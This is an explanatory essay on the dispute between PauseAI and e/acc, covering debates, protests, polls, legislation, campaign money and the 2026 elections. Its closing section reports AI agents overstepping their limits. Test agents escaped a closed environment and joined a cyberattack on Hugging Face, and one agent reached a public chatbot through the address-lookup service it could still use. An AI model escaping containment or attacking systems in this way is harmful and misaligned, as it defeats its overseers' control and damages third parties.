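Later they discussed whether people should be free to publish the designs of F-16 fighter jets, and whether technology helps attackers more than defenders. In the longest chapter, 36 minutes on institutions and regulation, Jezos warned about centralised control and too much legislation, while Leahy argued that fast-moving technology needs rules. Leahy agreed that they had similar ideas of how the world works. Even the hostile blogger thought that Jezos had asked excellent questions and that Leahy had no good answer to many of them. Both men said afterwards that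 it had been a good discussion.

The goodwill ended back on Twitter, where Jezos accused Leahy of grandstanding and of having called for violence. Leahy had argued that competition needs limits, and that people can compete peacefully because the state forbids them to attack one another and will use force to stop them. The blogger thought Leahy had worded this carelessly but had threatened nobody, and noted that Jezos had objected only mildly at the time. The blogger's reading seems right, since Leahy was describing how any law works.

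Critics also accused pause advocates of calling for violence because of Yudkowsky's remark about bombing a rogue data centre. Shapira has answered that a strictly enforced treaty "isn't a call for violence", because every serious rule relies on force as a last resort. This is a good reply for domestic law but a weaker one between countries, where no police force has authority over both sides and the country whose data centre is bombed may respond with war.

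### Did PauseAI and e/acc ever meet?

There is little record of the two sides meeting directly. The closest example is an X Space in September 2023 in which Shapira debated Jezos, bayeslord and other accelerationists. He published the recording as Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). He seems to have spoken for himself, and there is no sign that PauseAI arranged the debate or sent him.

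At the end of Verdon's Manifold interview, a documentary maker asked whether he would want China to pause AI development if the United States did. He replied that even if the two countries made a deal, they would secretly keep developing AI because it offers "too much upside". He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he called purely destructive.

That is true of bombs but not of nuclear technology as a whole. The International Atomic Energy Agency, PauseAI's model for an AI regulator, inspects civilian reactors because countries want the electricity but might also secretly build weapons. Verdon's prediction that governments would cheat is a more serious objection, since even a small secret programme could matter if it produced a large advantage. But he didn't address whether governments could in practice hide enormous data centres from inspectors.

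His deeper fear was that one company or government would become so much more capable than everyone else that it could control them. He wanted a "Second Amendment for AI compute", a right to own computing power like the American right to own guns. A pause would worsen this fear if it exempted governments, but not obviously if it bound them too.

### PauseAI's protests

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and another group, No AGI, brought a few dozen people to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. OpenAI had recently removed a ban on military uses from its policies, and the protesters objected to its work with the Pentagon and to its pursuit of AGI.

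PauseAI's next big effort was on 13 May, a week before governments met in Seoul for the second global AI summit. Its supporters protested in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil and Germany, but in small numbers. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted "20 or so" people outside the British technology ministry in London, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe".

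These protesters don't fit the doomer stereotype very well. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her kind of work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, though she mainly feared more dangerous AI to come. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, accused AI companies of treating workers badly and stealing other people's work. Anthony Bailey said that AI could bring benefits, but that the most profitable systems might also be the easiest to lose control of. Someone could agree with any of these complaints and still think extinction unlikely.

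PauseAI tried to keep its public message moderate. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that people don't associate it with extreme views. This was sensible because its opponents were looking for signs of fanaticism, but the controls could only affect people who spoke or acted for PauseAI.

### Stop AI and the charge of radicalisation

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI, but they pushed for illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which targeted OpenAI. Reichstadter also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

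That same month, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

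On 10 April 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025, he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and that he posted nothing more.

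Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed talk of extinction. She told Goldman that when prominent doomers keep saying the end is imminent, some young and anxious followers will turn to extreme action even if nobody tells them to. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", though she accepted that Elmore has never advocated violence.

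PauseAI condemned the attack. It said the suspect had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore added that the suspect had never held any official role and had used a public, global server separate from the channels where PauseAI US organises. She heard the news on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

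Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people were too quick to lump campaigners for regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the campaigners' mere existence, and he recommended engaging with them. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after others had ignored their concerns.

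Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, and the suspect's talk of midnight fits it. A person who believes a company is about to kill everyone has a stronger motive to attack it than someone who just dislikes its products. But two disturbed or violent people are too few to show how often warnings of extinction have that effect, and the warnings could still be true. People have also attacked over other grievances. Qureshi, introducing a June 2026 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, groups the attack on Altman's home with a shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre, and treats both as populist anger at AI.

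If high stakes are enough to radicalise people, accelerationists have to be careful too. Andreessen called preventable deaths from slowing AI "a form of murder", and a follower who took that literally could see regulators as murderers.

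## Did the dispute change public opinion or policy?

There is no good evidence that either movement changed public opinion. Most Americans favoured slowing AI before PauseAI existed, and e/acc never won many of them over. Accelerationists' allies had more success with policy, especially in Washington in 2025, but commercial interests and rivalry with China also pushed policy in that direction. These allies did worse in 2026, for reasons mostly unrelated to PauseAI.

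### Surveys on slowing AI

On 3 April 2023, days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In all, 69% supported it (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure. PauseAI's five protesters didn't gather in Brussels until seven weeks later, so they can't have produced that majority.

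The survey question was worded somewhat in favor of a pause, because it began with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one. A commenter in the online discussion *New survey* objected that it didn't mention anyone who disagreed. YouGov then tried other wordings, including one with an argument against the pause, and support stayed at around 60%.

A tougher proposal was less popular. When the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", 49% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to AI Impacts. Different samples and dates may explain some of the drop in support, but the words "legally enforced" probably put people off. That wording is also much closer to PauseAI's demand than YouGov's question is.

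The same think tank got a more striking result when it asked about speed in general. In AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. This appears to be the poll of 1,001 voters described in the institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, which YouGov ran from 18 to 21 July 2023 with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In a more detailed version of the question, the share who wanted to speed AI up rose to 15%.

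That version comes from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which also reports a separate 2023 survey about the pace of AI. In that survey, 49% of respondents thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it was too slow. One likely reason 49% is so far below 72% is that these respondents could say the pace was fine.

Sponsors affect polls mainly by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to put in the headline, so it helps to compare polls from sponsors with different aims. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with keeping America ahead of China. About 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults and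 reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible.

The preference for caution seems real, although the size of the majority depends a lot on the question asked. But people who tell a pollster that they want slower AI development haven't had to give anything up for it.

No published survey seems to have measured how many people had heard of PauseAI or e/acc. Showing that PauseAI changed opinion would require evidence such as views shifting more in places where it campaigned than in similar places where it didn't. Without such evidence, the release of ChatGPT, worries about jobs and ordinary news coverage are better explanations for changes in opinion, because they reached far more people.

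### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight was over California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill was much milder than a pause because it didn't limit how large a model developers could train.

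Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, was one of the bill's loudest opponents. The firm argued that the bill would deter developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, because the original developer might be held liable for what others did with them. Wiener accused Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of spreading false claims about the bill, including that founders could go to prison if someone misused their models. Andreessen and Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, had both put "e/acc" in their profiles a year earlier.

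Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give people a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

E/acc seems to have had little influence on the veto. Investors in AI start-ups would have opposed a costly new law even if the movement had never existed. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom's stated reasons were about which models to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which an accelerationist would have been unlikely to sign. The overlap between accelerationists and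 the bill's opponents still matters, because it connected accelerationists to people who had lobbyists, while PauseAI relied on volunteers.

### "Doomers" in the White House

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI.

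Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that big companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from competitors, much as Andreessen had argued in his story of Baptists and bootleggers. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, since Andreessen had invested in Vance's venture capital fund. But Vance also talked about American workers and the danger of relying on authoritarian governments for technology, which are not e/acc themes, and he did not mention the biological or cosmic future of intelligence.

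David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went furthest in adopting the accelerationists' vocabulary. In August 2025 he posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to the prediction that one leading AI would improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind, and he pointed out that the best models from several companies were performing about equally well. This was a fair observation about 2025, but it addressed only one of the fears of people called "doomers". Companies with similar models could still lose control of them, and a close race may give each more reason to cut corners.

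Officials' use of the word "doomer" is the best evidence that e/acc influenced the government, but it is only evidence of influence on language. Even that influence is uncertain, because people had used the word for pessimists about oil supplies and the climate long before e/acc. Rivalry with China is enough to explain the policy itself. The administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and a government that believes it is in a race has reason to move quickly whether or not it accepts e/acc's philosophy.

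### The ban on state AI laws

Accelerationists' allies lost heavily in the Senate on 1 July 2025. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Child safety campaigners, state attorneys general and Republican governors had also objected to the ban. Few of them were asking for a pause, and many would not have considered themselves decels.

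Large AI companies had a financial interest in the ban, since following one set of federal rules would cost them less than following fifty sets of state rules, and having no rules would cost them even less. Supporters also argued that differing state laws would help China. The White House later tried to get a similar result by executive order. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described the order as a challenge to voters "across blue and red states, from California to South Dakota".

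### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups launched in August 2025, took the argument into elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists donations of $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The network argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws. Andreessen had made the first two arguments in 2023. But a donor could accept all three arguments without having heard of e/acc, and OpenAI's president has a commercial interest in the result.

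The other side also had industry money. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a fundraising group for AI safety. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so this was partly a contest between AI companies over the rules they would face. By 6 November 2026, Gage counts $27.9 million of election spending by groups on Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million, about 60% more, by groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the power of big technology companies. PauseAI, which could barely fund its British branch, did not operate on this scale.

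### The argument for switching sides

On 1 April 2025 a member of PauseAI published *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a joke with a serious idea. It starts from the claim that the speed of AI depends on policy, policy depends on public opinion, and opinion turns against a technology after visible disasters. Its example is nuclear power, which causes far fewer deaths than fossil fuels but stagnated after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

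If that is right, PauseAI should worry that modest safety work will prevent the small accidents that might have frightened people, while companies continue towards a catastrophe. The post compares such work to equipping a car for rough ground "so that it can drive more smoothly off a cliff". By the same reasoning, accelerationists should want safety rules now, because a disaster could lead to a slowdown lasting decades.

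The advice to accelerationists is quite good, and one commenter who recognised the joke still agreed with it. The advice to PauseAI is terrible because it depends on an accident bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to be the catastrophe, and nobody can arrange that. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

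*Explaining the Joke* responds to the joke and to more ordinary versions of the same worry, such as that campaigners might use up their political capital too early, or seem alarmist and make people less willing to listen later. It argues that nobody can know in advance how the public will respond to a disaster, because the response depends on which explanations and policies are already familiar. The author thought that in 2025 American liberals mostly saw AI as overhyped and harmful to marginalised people, while conservatives saw a race with China. The author expected each group to fit a new accident into its existing story unless somebody had already offered a better one. PauseAI's job was to offer that better story before a disaster, or to "carve out the riverbed" before the flood. The author also argued that waiting would let AI become as hard to remove from the economy as fossil fuels.

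On this view, even a five-minute pause would be worthwhile if it were international and enforced, because countries would first have to negotiate a treaty, agree on inspections and win over their voters, and they could use all of that again. This is a decent answer to people who ask what six months would achieve. It also makes the demand look much harder to meet, because almost all the work comes before the pause begins.

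The evidence that activism works is weaker. The author reports that between a quarter and a half of the people he talked to while handing out flyers were open to the idea of extinction risk, and that most of the others paid more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. People who stop to talk about a flyer are not a random sample. He also estimates, from interviews, that five to ten personal letters can shift a legislator who has no settled view. This is plausible for a new issue, but nobody has tested it for AI.

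A commenter cited experiments in which people read about protests and then rated their support for the movement. Average support was 3.07 after moderate protests and about 2.6 after extreme ones. The author replied that someone can dislike a protest and still come to agree with its cause, and that PauseAI keeps its own protests legal and non-disruptive. The experiments are therefore a bigger problem for Stop AI than for PauseAI.

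### The marches and elections of 2026

PauseAI's London march in early 2026 showed how the movement could grow. The protesters had come for many different reasons. Organisers counted 500 of them over the day. Pull the Plug, a new group co-founded by a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, helped organise the march. It wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. A reporter from Transformer met illustrators angry about companies copying their work, many people worried about data centres and water, and a computer scientist who feared extinction. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, told the crowd that they didn't agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down".

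A march in San Francisco the same year drew about 200 people. These are small numbers. A coalition this broad could also split once it has to choose a policy, since an illustrator might be satisfied with a copyright law that does nothing about the risk of human extinction.

Voters had more effect. In November 2026 Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, and people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Gage reports that 40 of the 41 went against the industry. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. All 11 candidates targeted by two groups campaigning against the power of AI companies also lost, although in a landslide some would probably have lost anyway.

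Observers disagree about how much AI affected the election. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victory to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, which is probably closer to the truth. The exit poll put AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been annoyed about electricity bills rather than afraid of AI, and people can call an issue important while voting for the party they always support.

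Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027 if Trump will sign it. The law would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. That would be close to PauseAI's proposal for a regulator, but companies could keep building whatever the regulator approved. Limits on data centres might slow AI sooner. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If so, local voters will have slowed AI more than the pause movement has, at least until companies find somewhere else to build.

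### OpenAI's halts to training

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped from a closed environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down.

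OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and product work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that its written policy required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

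The second halt came after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot on 20 September. It did this through the service that looks up website addresses, which it could still reach. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI still relied on closed test environments to contain models during research.

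The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of visible failure described in the April Fool's post, and it slowed OpenAI more in a few weeks than three years of protests had. The post's serious reply also has some support. After the attack, safety experts published a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI described its own halt as "pacing". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to do this "across labs and across countries". People had spent years developing that idea, but nobody has shown that OpenAI got it from PauseAI in particular, and the August announcement doesn't mention protesters.

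By September, Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked this to the agents' escapes and to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". This is very close to what PauseAI asked for outside a Microsoft office in 2023.

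OpenAI's pause was much smaller than the one PauseAI wanted. OpenAI halted part of its own work for days or weeks, until it had fixed particular security problems. Its competitors carried on, and Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. PauseAI wanted governments to stop every developer at once until somebody could show that the most powerful general systems were safe, and it would not have let OpenAI decide when to start again.
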